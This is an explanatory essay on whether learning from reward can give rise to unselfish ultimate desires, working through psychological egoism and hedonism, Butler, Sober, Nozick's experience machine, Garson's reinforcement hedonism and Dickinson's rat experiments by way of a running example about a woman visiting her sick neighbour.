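# Can learning from reward produce unselfish ultimate desires?

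## Ultimate desires, selfishness and learning from reward

Psychological egoism is the thesis that everything people do is ultimately for their own good. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that "no man giveth but with intention of good to himself." Jeremy Bentham later held a version in which pleasure and pain are the only ultimate motives. Joseph Butler and David Hume replied that people sometimes care about others with no further aim. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, most philosophers have sided with them, although psychologists and economists have often taken egoism for granted. Psychological egoism is a claim about the motives people actually have, while ethical egoism is about whether they ought to have them.

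Learning makes the dispute harder to resolve. People, other animals and some AI systems come to pursue some things because reward followed certain actions or thoughts. If someone came to care about another person in this way, the caring may seem to be ultimately a pursuit of reward.

Suppose Ana's neighbour falls ill. She visits him one afternoon, mostly out of politeness. He improves a little, and she feels good. The same thing happens on her next visit. Two months later she is visiting several times a week, and if a friend asks why, she says she wants him to get well. That may be true, but she would probably have stopped if the visits hadn't made her feel good, so she may instead want the feeling and visit him only to get it. Her behaviour so far fits either explanation.

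### What Ana might want

Philosophers usually frame the question in terms of ultimate desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* sets out the standard account, in which a person reasons from a desire and a belief to a further desire. For example, someone who wants an espresso and believes that the best one is at the bar on Main Street comes to want to go to that bar. Her desire to go there is instrumental, meaning that she has it only because she believes that fulfilling it will serve another desire. A person must also have some desires that are not instrumental, called ultimate desires, because otherwise the reasoning would run in a circle or go back forever.

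Ana's desire to catch the bus to her neighbour's street is instrumental on anybody's view. The disagreement is about where the chain begins. It might run like this:

Desire to feel good → belief that his recovery will bring the feeling → desire for his recovery → visit

Or it might be shorter:

Desire for his recovery → belief that company will help him → visit

The word "merely" in the definition matters because Ana may want her neighbour to recover for his own sake and also because she looks forward to how she will feel. Her desire for his recovery is then still ultimate, although she also has an instrumental reason for it.

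The two chains differ in the content of the desire at their head. The content of a desire is what has to come true for the person to get what she wanted. She can get what she wanted in this sense without feeling anything. May (2011), in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism*, calls this the "logical sense" of satisfaction, a phrase borrowed from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Suppose the neighbour moves to another city and recovers there, and Ana never hears of it. She got what she wanted if she wanted him to recover, but not if she wanted the good feeling.

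May also defines self-directed and other-directed desires, refining definitions by the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson. A desire is self-directed if its content represents the agent and nobody else, and other-directed if its content represents somebody else and not the agent. To count as representing the agent, the desire must represent that person as oneself. A man who sees someone's hair on fire and wants to help that person, without realising that he is looking into a mirror, therefore has an other-directed desire. Wanting an enemy dead is also other-directed, so a definition of altruism has to include welfare. The content of an other-regarding desire is the welfare of someone other than the agent, though many papers also use "other-directed" for this narrower idea.

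Some desires involve both oneself and another person. Ana might want, for its own sake, to be the one who nurses her neighbour back to health. Sober and Wilson put such relational desires in a separate category, outside both egoism and altruism. The philosopher Stephen Stich and his colleagues find them hard to classify and conclude that egoism and altruism are somewhat vague theses. May classifies them by their essential beneficiaries, the people who must benefit, as the person with the desire represents the matter, for the desire to be satisfied. In one of his cases, a driver named Nate sees a car flip over and rushes to help the woman trapped under it, with the ultimate desire that he help her. The desire involves Nate, but only the woman has to benefit for it to be satisfied, so May counts it as altruistic. In another case, Milhouse wants to steal an enjoyable kiss from Lisa and does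 not care how she feels about it. This desire is egoistic because Milhouse is its only essential beneficiary.

May's test seems the better guide for Ana because it depends on whose welfare she is after, not on whether her desire is partly about herself. By that test, her desire to be the one who helps is altruistic as long as it is ultimate. But if she wants to be the helper because helping gives her a sense of power over him, as an egoist might well suspect, then that desire is instrumental, and the desire behind it is for something for herself.

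### Egoism, hedonism and altruism as theses

Psychological egoism is the thesis that all ultimate desires are for the agent's own welfare. Psychological hedonism is a narrower form of egoism, on which the agent's only ultimate desires are to have pleasure and avoid pain. Psychological altruism is the thesis that some ultimate desires are for the welfare of others.

Egoism is the view that all ultimate desires are for the agent's own good, whereas altruism is the view that some are for the good of others, so the egoist has much more to defend. A single counterexample refutes egoism. If Ana once wanted her neighbour's recovery for its own sake, egoism is false, even if every other ultimate desire anyone has ever had was for their own good.

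Showing that reward can produce an unselfish ultimate desire would not show that it often does. Gregory Kavka described a weaker position, "predominant egoism", on which unselfish action is rare and mostly confined to cases where the agent gives up little and others gain a lot, or where friends and family benefit. A single unselfish act does not refute this position, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) describes as empirically plausible.

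Egoism and altruism cannot both be true, but they can both be false, because some ultimate desires are neither selfish nor altruistic. If Ana, out of spite, wants her neighbour's landlord to suffer as an end in itself, she is not seeking anyone's welfare, including her own. Bernard Williams imagined a madman who wants a chimpanzees' tea party held in the cathedral, and who might arrange for it in his will, in which case he could not enjoy it. Ultimate desires like these would make egoism false without showing that altruism is true.

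The desire for fame is harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism lists it among typical self-interested desires, along with the desires for pleasure and riches. But Hume grouped fame with power and vengeance, as things people may seek "without any regard to interest". A poet who wants strangers to read her in two hundred years wants something about herself, but she won't be alive to enjoy it. On May's wording, her desire is egoistic only if she represents the fame as a benefit to herself.

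"Selfish" does not mean the same as "egoistic". An ultimate desire for a nap that one has earned, and that inconveniences nobody, is egoistic because it is a desire for one's own benefit, but nobody would call it selfish. In ordinary speech, selfishness also involves, roughly, a disregard for other people where one owes them regard. Even if Ana turned out to want nothing but the good feeling, "selfish" would be a harsh word for a woman who spends her afternoons with a sick man.

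People also stretch the word "selfish" in the opposite direction, calling every action selfish because it fulfils some desire of the agent's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism compares a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save the others with one who pushes a comrade onto it to save himself. Each does what he most wants to do, so this usage makes them equally selfish. It is therefore useless for the question about Ana, since she would count as selfish whatever she wanted.

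### How learning from reward works

An old argument for egoism is that parents have to use reward and punishment to teach children to care about others, so children come to care about others as a means of getting rewards and avoiding punishment. The strength of this argument depends on what a learner acquires when it learns from reward.

"Reward" here has a technical meaning that Pober (2025), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, takes from the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder: "what makes something a reward is that it triggers a specific sort of learning." A reward in this sense doesn't have to be earned. In this kind of learning, the learner estimates how much reward to expect from an option, which is the option's value, and compares that estimate with the reward that arrives. The difference is the prediction error.

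Pober illustrates the two directions of error with two examples. Marge is disgusted by the thought of frog legs, tries them out of politeness to her host, and loves them. The reward exceeds what she expected, so the error is positive, and afterwards she orders frog legs when she can. Homer buys a chocolate bar that he adored as a child and finds it much too sweet. His error is negative, and the value he assigns to the bar goes down.

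A short rule captures the process:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The value, V, is the learner's current estimate of the reward that an option will bring. The reward the learner receives this time is r, and the prediction error is r − V. The learning rate, α (alpha), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old V. The idea goes back to a model of conditioning that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reinforcement Learning*, it was among the earliest models to use the gap between predicted and obtained outcomes as a teaching signal.

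Suppose visiting the neighbour starts with a value of 0 for Ana, every visit brings a reward of 1, and α is 0.2. The first visit raises the value to 0.2. On the second, the error is 0.8, so the value rises by 0.16, to 0.36. After the third it is about 0.49, and after the tenth about 0.89. The steps shrink because the reward surprises her less each time. If Ana tends to choose whatever has the higher value, she will visit more and more often. If the reward then stops, so that r is 0, the value drops by a fifth at each further visit, to about 0.71 after one and about 0.1 after ten.

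This model is deliberately simple, and Ana does not do the arithmetic in her head, but two of its features bear on the puzzle. First, it has no term for what Ana believes about rewards or herself, so the value of visiting can rise without her ever reasoning that visits are a good way to feel good. Second, V can attach to anything the learner can represent, such as the act of visiting, the neighbour's being well, or the pleasant feeling itself, and the arithmetic is the same for each.

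Three different things are called reward, and they are easy to confuse. The reward signal, r in the rule, is whatever in the learner drives the learning. Felt pleasure is an experience. The rewarding object is something in the world, such as food or, for Ana, the colour coming back into her neighbour's face. Scientists do not always use the word in just one of these senses. *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors* applies it to any object, event or activity that promotes learning, draws an animal towards it or triggers positive emotion.

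Reward signals and feelings are easy to confuse because they often move together. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* summarises results from Robb Rutledge and colleagues, who had people play a gambling task and rate their happiness. The ratings went up after positive prediction errors and down after negative ones, so happiness followed the error, r − V, rather than the reward itself. Kent Berridge and colleagues manipulated rats' brains and found evidence that being motivated to get something can be separated from liking it. The fact that reward shaped what Ana wants therefore doesn't show that pleasure shaped it, still less that pleasure is what she wants.

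### Four grounds for calling a learned desire selfish

Suppose that reward did form Ana's desire for her neighbour's recovery. A critic who therefore calls the desire selfish could have any of four reasons, and some could be sound even if others are not.

One is the content of the desire. Here the critic holds that Ana ultimately wants to feel good herself, and wants her neighbour to be well only as a means to that. Psychological egoism and altruism, as defined above, are theses only about content. Ana's enjoyment of his recovery is not yet evidence of what she ultimately wants, if Butler was right that such enjoyment depends on wanting something besides enjoyment.

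Another ground for calling a desire selfish is how it formed. The critic may grant that Ana now wants the recovery for its own sake but object to how she came to want it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism describes an account in which all infants begin with only self-regarding desires, learn that other things, such as doing their duty, satisfy those desires, and in time pursue those things for their own sakes. A critic using this ground would count the self-regarding origin against the adult's desire.

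The critic may care less about the desire's past than about what sustains it now, which is the ground of dependence. Michael Slote argued in 1964 that the behaviourist psychology of the day gave egoism some support. On that theory, all higher motives derive from a few unlearned drives, such as hunger and thirst, and a learned motive dies out if the rewards of those drives stop coming. Slote called such motives functionally dependent; a motive that outlives the rewards behind it is functionally autonomous. To apply this test to Ana, one would have to find out whether she still wanted her neighbour to be well after his progress had stopped rewarding her. The philosopher Justin Garson treats dependence on the agent's pleasure as a form of hedonism in its own right, even when the desire is about something else.

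The last ground is whose benefit the desire serves. Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz (2019), whose view is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism, ask why natural selection favoured the mechanisms that produce desires. Learning from reward is ancient (sea slugs do it), and they argue that it evolved because it raised the fitness of the animal doing the learning. They therefore class the desires it produces as egoistically produced, including ultimate desires for the welfare of others. Their reasoning also depends on the desire's cause, since the animal has the desire only because it gained from having it. If Ana ultimately wants her neighbour to be well, they still count her desire as altruistic, though "non-classically" so, with a taint of egoism from the way she acquired it.

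## Wanting another's good and taking pleasure in it

Ana feels good when her neighbour improves, and an egoist may conclude that the feeling is what she wanted. Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, answered this kind of reasoning in the 1720s. He thought that people enjoy getting certain things because they already wanted them, so the enjoyment is a by-product of a desire for something other than enjoyment.

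### Butler's argument

Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), compares eating food with swallowing a stone. People would enjoy food no more than stones, he argues, if they had no appetite for it. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People get pleasure from some external things and not from others.
2. The pleasure comes from getting what they wanted. A hungry person wants food and does not want a stone.
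3. So a desire for the external thing must come before the pleasure.
4. So people desire some external things themselves, as distinct from the pleasure of getting them.
5. So not every desire is a desire for pleasure.

Tilley (2018) explains in *Butler's Stone* that "external" here covers anything except the person's own pleasure, so even a desire to sleep is a desire for an external thing. Tilley also limits the argument to some pleasures, because a cool breeze or a colourful sunset can please people who did not already want it.

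Suppose that on her fifth visit Ana hopes to find her neighbour better, finds that he is, and is glad. On Butler's account, she is glad because she had hoped for it. But she made her first visit out of politeness, and the good feeling she got from it may not have depended on any earlier desire, just as a breeze can be pleasant to someone who hadn't wanted one. If so, Butler's argument doesn't apply to that feeling.

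In *Psychological Egoism* (1978), Joel Feinberg applies the same reasoning to a possibly apocryphal story about Abraham Lincoln. Lincoln was telling a fellow passenger on a coach that all good deeds are selfish when they passed a sow whose piglets were drowning. He stopped the coach and pulled the piglets out. When the passenger asked how this was selfish, Lincoln said he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them. Feinberg replies that the rescue could not have given Lincoln peace of mind unless he had already cared about the pigs. He adds that Lincoln must have cared about them for their own sake, which is a much stronger claim.

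### Sober's objection

Elliott Sober objects that the desire Butler infers may itself be instrumental. The hungry person may want food only because she expects to enjoy it:

Desire for pleasure → belief that food will bring pleasure → desire for food → eating → pleasure

This chain includes everything Butler describes. The desire for food comes before the pleasure, and she would not have enjoyed the meal without that desire. But the desire for food itself came from an earlier desire for pleasure. If Ana's desire for her neighbour's recovery likewise came from a desire to feel good, she would be pleased when he recovered because she had wanted him to, but feeling good would have been her aim all along.

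Butler's argument has this gap because it is about the pleasure people receive, while the hedonist's claim is about the pleasure they expect. Even if pleasure comes after a desire, the expectation of it could have come first and caused the desire.

The argument therefore counts against the view that all desires are for pleasure, but not against the view that all ultimate desires are. Psychological hedonists need only the second view, and Tilley doubts that anyone has clearly defended the first in print. He points out that someone who did hold the first could still resist Butler by saying that "I want a new watch" is loose talk for "I want the pleasure I connect with owning a new watch", and rejecting Butler's premise in its ordinary sense. Most people, though, will think that a desire for a watch is for the watch itself, and for them Butler's argument is good enough on this point.

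An obvious repair is to add the premise that the pleasure requires an *ultimate* desire for the external thing. The conclusion would then follow, but hedonists deny this premise, so the argument would not persuade them.

Henry Home, Lord Kames, an eighteenth-century Scottish jurist, tried to close the gap another way. He argued that nobody can expect pleasure from a kind deed before wanting to do it, since without the desire the deed would bring no pleasure. If he were right, the expectation could not have produced the desire. But people can expect pleasure from something they do not yet want. A friend who volunteers at a hospice might tell Ana that visiting the sick will make her happier, and Ana might believe her and only then start wanting to visit. Tilley also considers a weaker version, that people lack *strong* evidence that something will please them until they want it. This fails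 too, because long experience of similar things can supply such evidence.

Feinberg also argues from the paradox of hedonism. He imagines a man, Jones, who doesn't care about knowledge, nature, art, sport, work or other people, and wants only to be happy. Feinberg argues that Jones will be miserable, because happiness comes to people who want other things for their own sake. He concludes that since some people are happy, some people must have such desires.

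This would avoid Sober's objection if things wanted only as a means to pleasure never brought pleasure, but that claim seems too strong. Many people take up dancing because they have heard it is fun, and then have fun. Some of them may come to love dancing itself, but their first enjoyable evening doesn't seem to depend on that love.

### What the pleasure leaves open

Butler's argument removes a common reason for believing hedonism, though it doesn't refute it. People usually feel pleased when they get what they want, and hedonism explains this by supposing that they ultimately wanted the pleasure. Tilley argues that this explanation is unnecessary if Butler is right about where some of these pleasures come from. Ana was pleased because she wanted her neighbour to recover and he did. That explains her pleasure equally well whether she wanted his recovery for his sake or for the feeling,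 so her pleasure is not evidence that the feeling was her aim.

Feinberg borrows a comparison from the psychologist William James. An ocean liner burns coal throughout an Atlantic crossing, but nobody would infer that the purpose of the voyage is to burn coal. Similarly, even if people always felt pleased when they got what they wanted, that would not show that they wanted it for the sake of the pleasure. In fact, people often get what they wanted and feel little, or feel let down.

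Another argument for egoism starts from the fact that a person's desires are her own. Ana wants the neighbour to recover, and if he does, her desire is satisfied. The egoist infers that she gets satisfaction, and concludes that she was pursuing her own satisfaction.

The egoist starts from the claim that every voluntary act comes from the agent's own motive. This is true but trivial, since nobody acts on someone else's desires. Butler had already objected to calling every desire self-love just because it is one's own, and Feinberg adds that a tautology of this kind cannot establish what people's desires are for. The egoist still has to show that every such motive is *selfish*, because whose desire it is doesn't settle what it is a desire for.

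The rest of the argument depends on two meanings of "satisfaction". When her neighbour recovers, Ana's desire is satisfied in May's logical sense, whether or not she feels contented. Even if she does, she may not have sought his recovery *in order to* feel contented. The egoist infers that she feels contented because her desire is satisfied, and that she sought this feeling because she has it, but gives no reason for either step.

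### Spite as a by-product case

Butler compares a man who ruins himself for a friend with one who ruins himself to destroy an enemy. Suppose a man spends his savings on lawsuits against a former business partner and is delighted when the partner goes bankrupt. By Butler's reasoning, he is delighted because he wanted the partner ruined. His delight doesn't show that he was seeking delight, just as Ana's pleasure doesn't show that she was seeking pleasure. If his desire is ultimate, it is neither egoistic nor altruistic, and the same is true of the spite Ana might feel towards her neighbour's landlord.

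Butler accepts this consequence. He says that love of one's neighbour is no further from self-love than hatred is, and that people may call both disinterested or neither. Feinberg suspects that people have sacrificed themselves to injure others as often as to help them. He gives no count, but even a few such cases would be awkward for egoists, who have to explain each one by a hidden benefit to the person making the sacrifice.

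The by-product point therefore shows at most that Ana could want something other than her own pleasure. This might be her neighbour's welfare, but it might also be keeping a promise to his sister, or being a person who doesn't give up. To find out which, one has to ask what would fulfil her desire.

### Hunger, the experience machine and the pill

Some egoists assume that every desire works like hunger, and that a hungry person wants to eat only for the feeling of being full. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* gives a counterexample in which a parent wants his young children to prosper long after his death and sets aside money he needs himself. If they do prosper then, he will no longer be able to feel anything, and he will never know whether his plan worked. He also gets little comfort from the attempt, because he is far from confident that it will succeed.

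Robert Nozick's experience machine, which he described in 1974 and again in 1989, separates feelings from facts more sharply. The machine can give a person any experiences she likes, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves her back, and while connected she won't remember connecting. In the 1989 version she must choose whether to enter for life. Other people can use machines too, so she needn't stay out to help them. Nozick expected most people to refuse.

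Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine to argue against a theory of well-being on which only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. Refusing to enter the machine bears more directly on psychological hedonism, because that is a claim about what people want. Someone who ultimately wants only pleasure, and believes the machine would give her more of it, ought to go in.

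Most people say they would refuse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports refusal rates of 84% in a 2014 study by Weijers and 71% in a 2018 study by Hindriks and Douven. Their reasons are less clear. About a third of Weijers's refusers seemed to ignore the terms of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. Another 9% of those who refused his two-year version gave a hedonist's reason, such as "getting out every two years would be depressing".

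Some people may refuse the experience machine because they prefer to leave things as they are. When De Brigard asked people in 2010 to imagine that they were already connected to the machine, only 13% chose reality in one version of the question. Weijers asked what a stranger should do who had already spent half her life in the machine, and 55% chose the machine. High refusal rates therefore may not reliably measure how much people value reality. These results also give psychological hedonists little support, since a preference for leaving things alone is not obviously a desire for pleasure.

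A sincere refusal need not be altruistic, even from someone who fully understands the terms of the story. She might refuse because she wants to *be* a great poet, which is a desire about herself. In a passage quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *The Experience Machine*, Nozick thought that many people want contact with a reality deeper than anything human beings can construct, which is not a desire for anyone's welfare.

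Some of Weijers's participants refused to enter Nozick's experience machine because they had responsibilities to others, and some philosophers in a 2018 study by Löhr said they could not ignore a husband and son. These answers complicate the debate about well-being, because Nozick had told people to set such worries aside, but they are among the more interesting ones for anyone who wants to know what people ultimately desire. They are only self-reports, though, and people are often wrong about their own motives.

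Suppose Ana could take a pill that would make her believe, for the rest of her life, that her neighbour had recovered. She would feel as glad as if he had, and she would forget taking the pill. She would stop visiting, and without company he would get worse. If she wants only the good feeling, she should take the pill, since it is faster and more reliable than months of visits. If she wants him to get well, the pill would give her the feeling but leave that desire unsatisfied. Butler made a similar distinction when he wrote that benevolence, as a natural affection, is gratified by "the actual accomplishment" of the other person's good.

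Hindriks and Douven tested a different pill, which greatly increases pleasure without changing how people perceive the world. When they offered this pill instead of the machine, the share choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. A plausible explanation is that people mind losing touch with their surroundings more than they mind pleasure from an artificial source. Ana's pill would cut her off from the truth about her neighbour in particular, so it is a better test of whether she cares about him.

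She might still refuse it for reasons that have little to do with him, such as hating to be deceived or thinking it her duty to keep visiting. A reversed pill helps separate these motives. Suppose Ana can have him cured, but only by taking a pill that makes her believe he has died. If her concern is to avoid being deceived, she should refuse. She should also refuse if she wants only to feel good, because the pill would leave her grieving. If she accepts, his welfare seems to matter to her apart from her feelings and her beliefs about him. A sense of duty might also lead her to accept, so even this case doesn't isolate altruism completely.

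### The unpleasantness of choosing

A hedonist has a reply to all of these cases. When Ana considers the false-belief pill, it pains her to picture her neighbour alone and getting worse. She refuses the pill to stop the pain she feels *now*, and the bliss it would bring later hardly motivates her. In the reversed case, the thought of leaving him uncured hurts more at that moment than the prospect of grief. The parent who provides for his children is likewise relieving a present worry. The philosopher Silverstein similarly argued in 2000 that people's reluctance to enter the experience machine comes from the desire for pleasure.

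This reply is partly right. People put off going to the dentist even when they know they will be better off for it, so an unpleasant moment can outweigh a larger benefit later. Distress at the idea of plugging in probably explains some refusals, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows, but nobody has shown that it explains most. The reply is also consistent, since if people always choose whichever option feels least bad at the moment of choosing, Ana can refuse the pill and still want only pleasure and relief.

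However, many hedonists think people weigh up the pleasure they can expect over time. On that view, Ana should swallow the pill at once, since the guilt would last a few seconds and then vanish along with the memory. To explain her refusal, the hedonist has to adopt a less familiar view, on which people are governed by how their options feel to them now.

The reply also depends on the inference James's ocean liner example was meant to discredit. If Ana wanted her neighbour to be well for his own sake, she would find the thought of abandoning him painful, so her pain doesn't show that she refuses the pill to escape the pain.

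The hedonist also has to explain why the thought of her neighbour getting worse hurts Ana at all. An instrumental desire normally goes away when a better means becomes available. A woman who wants to go to a particular bar only for its espresso loses interest in the bar once she can get the same espresso at home. If Ana wanted her neighbour's recovery only for the good feeling, she should lose interest in it once she has the pill, and the thought of his getting worse should stop troubling her. The hedonist can say that the distress is a separate reaction, perhaps left over from her upbringing, which his suffering triggers automatically. That could be true, but it is an extra assumption, and the thought experiment gives no independent reason to believe it.

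So given this reply, hedonism isn't refuted, but it isn't more likely either. A further test would be to remove the distress and see what Ana does. If a sedative kept her from feeling anything about the choice, a hedonist should expect her to take the pill, while someone who thinks she cares about her neighbour should expect her to refuse it. We can only guess what an imaginary woman would do, but the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues put real people in situations where they could escape their distress without helping.

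## Reward as the cause of a desire and reward as its object

There is a fairly simple argument that reward can cause a desire without being its object. Ana came to want her neighbour to recover through visits that felt good. A critic may conclude that she must really want the good feeling, but this assumes that whatever causes a desire is also what the desire is for.

### The argument in five steps

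1. When reward follows something an agent thinks or does, it strengthens whatever representation was guiding her at the time.
2. What the resulting desire is about depends on that representation, and not on the event that strengthened it.
3. The representation can be of another person's welfare.
4. Reward can strengthen it even if the agent has no belief that the other person's welfare will bring her pleasure, or anything else she wants.
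5. So reward can produce a desire that is both ultimate and other-regarding.

A representation here is anything in the agent's mind that stands for a state of affairs. Suppose that on her fourth visit Ana climbs the stairs wondering whether her neighbour has managed to eat. She finds that he has finished a bowl of soup, and a reward signal follows. By premise 1, the signal strengthens the thought that led her to climb the stairs, which was about his eating again. The next week that thought comes to her sooner and motivates her more strongly, and she never had to think about her own mood for this to happen.

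Her cousin Marta visits the same man because she has read that visiting the sick cheers up the visitor. On her way there, she thinks about how cheerful she will feel. The visit does cheer her up, and that reward strengthens her desire to feel cheerful. The two women can receive the same reward and end up wanting different things, because different thoughts guided them.

Premise 2 separates the cause of a desire from its content. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with the desire for water. People may have this desire only because it helped their ancestors pass on their genes, but it is still a desire for water and not for passing on genes. Alex Turner has similarly argued that reward shapes what an AI system does without thereby becoming its goal.

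Someone might reject premise 2 by arguing that a desire's function determines its content. Some philosophers hold that a mental state that persists because of its association with some result has the function of bringing about that result. On this view, if Ana's desire persists because it leads to pleasure, its function is to bring about pleasure. But anyone who takes this function to be the desire's content needs a reason to stop at pleasure. The same reasoning would extend from pleasure to survival and from survival to reproduction, which would imply that nobody has ever simply wanted a drink.

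Premise 1 is easier to doubt, because it is an empirical claim about how learning works. Reward sometimes strengthens only a link between a situation and an action, with no goal involved. The lecture notes *Preference vs Aversion* call this process habitual and contrast it with a goal-directed process, in which the agent represents an outcome and how to get it. If Ana's visits became this kind of habit, reward would have produced a routine but no new desire. She might find herself on the Tuesday bus much as people find themselves driving to an office where they no longer work.

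Ana may also have thought on the stairs about both the soup and the warm feeling she was going to get. Reward might then strengthen both thoughts, though the argument doesn't establish in what proportion. She would end up with mixed motives, and egoism would still be false even if only one of them were an unselfish ultimate desire.

The conclusion is only that reward *can* produce an unselfish ultimate desire. It removes one reason for thinking that Ana is selfish but leaves open whether she is. It is also a reply to the old argument for egoism based on how parents use praise to teach children kindness. A boy whose mother praises him for sharing a biscuit may have been thinking about either the praise or his sister.

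### Garson's two kinds of hedonism

Premise 4 relies on a distinction from Garson's *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* (2016) between two ways pleasure might govern what people want. According to *inferential hedonism*, a person wants something other than pleasure only because she believes that getting it will promote her pleasure. She usually believes that it will cause pleasure, but she can also believe that it is part of pleasure, as when someone thinks of health as part of being happy. Garson chose the name because the agent starts with a desire for pleasure and infers from it a desire for something else, such as a friend's recovery. This is the kind of hedonism philosophers usually have in mind.

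According to *reinforcement hedonism*, ultimate desires can be about anything, including other people's welfare, but they persist only because they are associated with the agent's pleasure, whatever she believes about that association. Garson uses "pleasure" to include the avoidance of pain. If a desire lost this association, it would soon disappear. Garson compares this to natural selection. A person has a population of ultimate desires, some perhaps inborn and others acquired, and pleasure determines which last. He admits the analogy is loose, since desires don't reproduce.

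The two views make different predictions. Suppose Ana's doctor truthfully tells her that a new medicine will permanently stop her from enjoying anything, and she believes him. If she wanted her neighbour's recovery only because she expected to enjoy it, she should lose interest in it immediately. If reinforcement hedonism is right, her desire should persist for a while and fade only as her visits go unrewarded. Under the simple learning rule, the value of visiting also falls gradually, because only unrewarded visits lower it and the doctor's announcement has no effect. Her desire might also never fade, in which case both kinds of hedonism would be wrong about her.

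A hedonist might reply that the learned value is a kind of belief, since it is an estimate of future reward. Garson leaves room for this reply, because he has no special theory of belief and notes that different accounts of belief would give slightly different versions of inferential hedonism. But calling the value a belief uses the word much more loosely than usual. Ordinary beliefs change in response to what people learn from others, but this value changes only when a reward arrives or fails to arrive. An instrumental desire depends on a belief of the ordinary kind, and Ana may never have had such a belief.

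### LaFollette's cook and vegetarian

Garson developed reinforcement hedonism from a remark by the philosopher Hugh LaFollette. In *The Truth in Psychological Egoism*, LaFollette (1988) rejects egoism but thinks it contains some truth. He imagines a woman who cooks a special meal because she wants to make her husband happy. She will probably be satisfied when he enjoys it, but she would have cooked it even if she had known it would bring her no direct satisfaction this time. Somebody who helps others only for her own satisfaction would gladly skip helping if she could get that satisfaction another way. So the two have different motives, even if both end up satisfied.

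LaFollette thinks egoists have noticed that even the first woman won't keep cooking such meals forever if they never satisfy her. In his view, people naturally do less of anything that fails to satisfy them in the end, including acting morally.

LaFollette's longer example is a meat-eater who decides, after struggling with the arguments, that she ought to become a vegetarian. At first she gives up meat out of duty, although she still likes it. She may get some satisfaction from living up to her principles, but LaFollette doubts that this will sustain her for long. Unless she comes to find the new diet satisfying in itself, she will eventually go back to meat. But habit will probably make it satisfying within a few months, and then she will eat this way because she wants to.

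LaFollette's claim is about activities and satisfaction, whereas Garson's is about desires and pleasure. Garson's claim is harder to defend because someone can stop doing a thing and still want what she was doing it for. LaFollette allows that the lapsed vegetarian may still think she ought not to eat meat, and feel guilty about her weakness. She seems to have kept some desire to be a vegetarian even though being one never satisfied her. Similarly, Ana might find the sickroom unbearable and stop going, but still want her neighbour to get well. LaFollette's observation is plausible, but one can accept it without accepting that desires depend on pleasure in the same way.

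### Fulfilment and imagination

Garson answers cases like these by saying that a desire can be associated with pleasure in two ways. Fulfilling the desire may regularly bring pleasure or be part of it, or the agent may enjoy *imagining* the desire fulfilled. His example of the second is a monk who has a lifelong desire for sex and never fulfils it. According to reinforcement hedonism, the desire lasts because the monk enjoys thinking about sex, which Garson calls a kind of "virtual reinforcement scheme". A desire for world peace could last in the same way.

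The lapsed vegetarian may enjoy picturing herself as someone who stuck to her principles. If Ana's neighbour moves to another city and she never hears from him, she can still enjoy picturing him out for a walk there. Imagination also explains how people can want something they don't expect to enjoy. A man may relish the thought of revenge while knowing that the act would probably be unpleasant. This is hard to reconcile with inferential hedonism, which implies that he should want revenge only if he believes it will bring him pleasure.

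Without this second kind of association, reinforcement hedonism would be implausible, because people keep some desires for decades without fulfilling them. But adding it makes the theory much harder to test, since people enjoy imagining almost anything they want. Desires that are painful to think about would help test it. Suppose a woman's son is missing at sea. She wants him to be alive, and every time she pictures him at the door she feels worse afterwards. If her desire is as strong after ten years as it was at the start, Garson would have to say that the brief pleasure of picturing him sustains it despite the pain that follows, which may be true but would need evidence.

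### Dickinson's melons and the sick rats

Garson's scientific support comes from a theory of the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson. *Preference vs Aversion* retells an anecdote that Dickinson and his colleague Bernard Balleine used to introduce the problem. Dickinson ate watermelon for the first time, drank red wine soon afterwards, and became mildly ill. The next day he was thirsty and went straight back to the melon stall. His appetite faded when he saw the slices, and when he managed a bite he discovered that he had an aversion to melon. If he already had the aversion when he woke up, it is strange that he set out for the stall, but if he didn't, it is strange that a perfectly good slice of melon could give it to him.

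Dickinson explained this by supposing that two systems control behaviour. One contains goals and beliefs about how to achieve them. The other consists of reflexes, habits and conditioned associations, and it responds to bodily conditions such as hunger, thirst and poisoning. The illness had changed the second system overnight, but the first still represented melon as something good to drink. That changed only when he encountered melon again and his disgust lowered its value as a goal.

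Dickinson called this the hedonic interface theory. As Garson explains it, people can invent goals that are bad for their bodies, so something has to keep their goals tied to their biological needs. Pleasure and displeasure do this by raising or lowering the values of goals, and they don't have to be goals themselves.

Balleine and Dickinson tested the idea on rats in an experiment published in 1991:

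- The rats learned to press a lever for sugar water, which was new to them.
- The researchers made some of the rats ill immediately and others after a delay. The rats in the delayed groups did not develop an aversion, so they served as a comparison.
- Some rats in each condition then tasted sugar water again, while others got plain water.
- All the rats went back to the lever, which no longer delivered anything. Their pressing therefore depended on the value they already placed on sugar water, and not on a new taste of it.

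Only the rats that had both developed the aversion and tasted sugar water again pressed less. The other rats with the aversion kept pressing for a drink that would have disgusted them, much as Dickinson walked back to the stall. Garson describes a version in which the nausea came hours after the drink, but in the 1991 experiment a delay prevented the aversion from forming.

Hunger works in a similar way. The review *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 study in which Balleine trained rats that weren't hungry to press a lever for an unfamiliar food. When he then made some of them hungry, they pressed no more than the others unless they had already eaten that food while hungry. The rats apparently had to learn from experience that the food was better when they were hungry.

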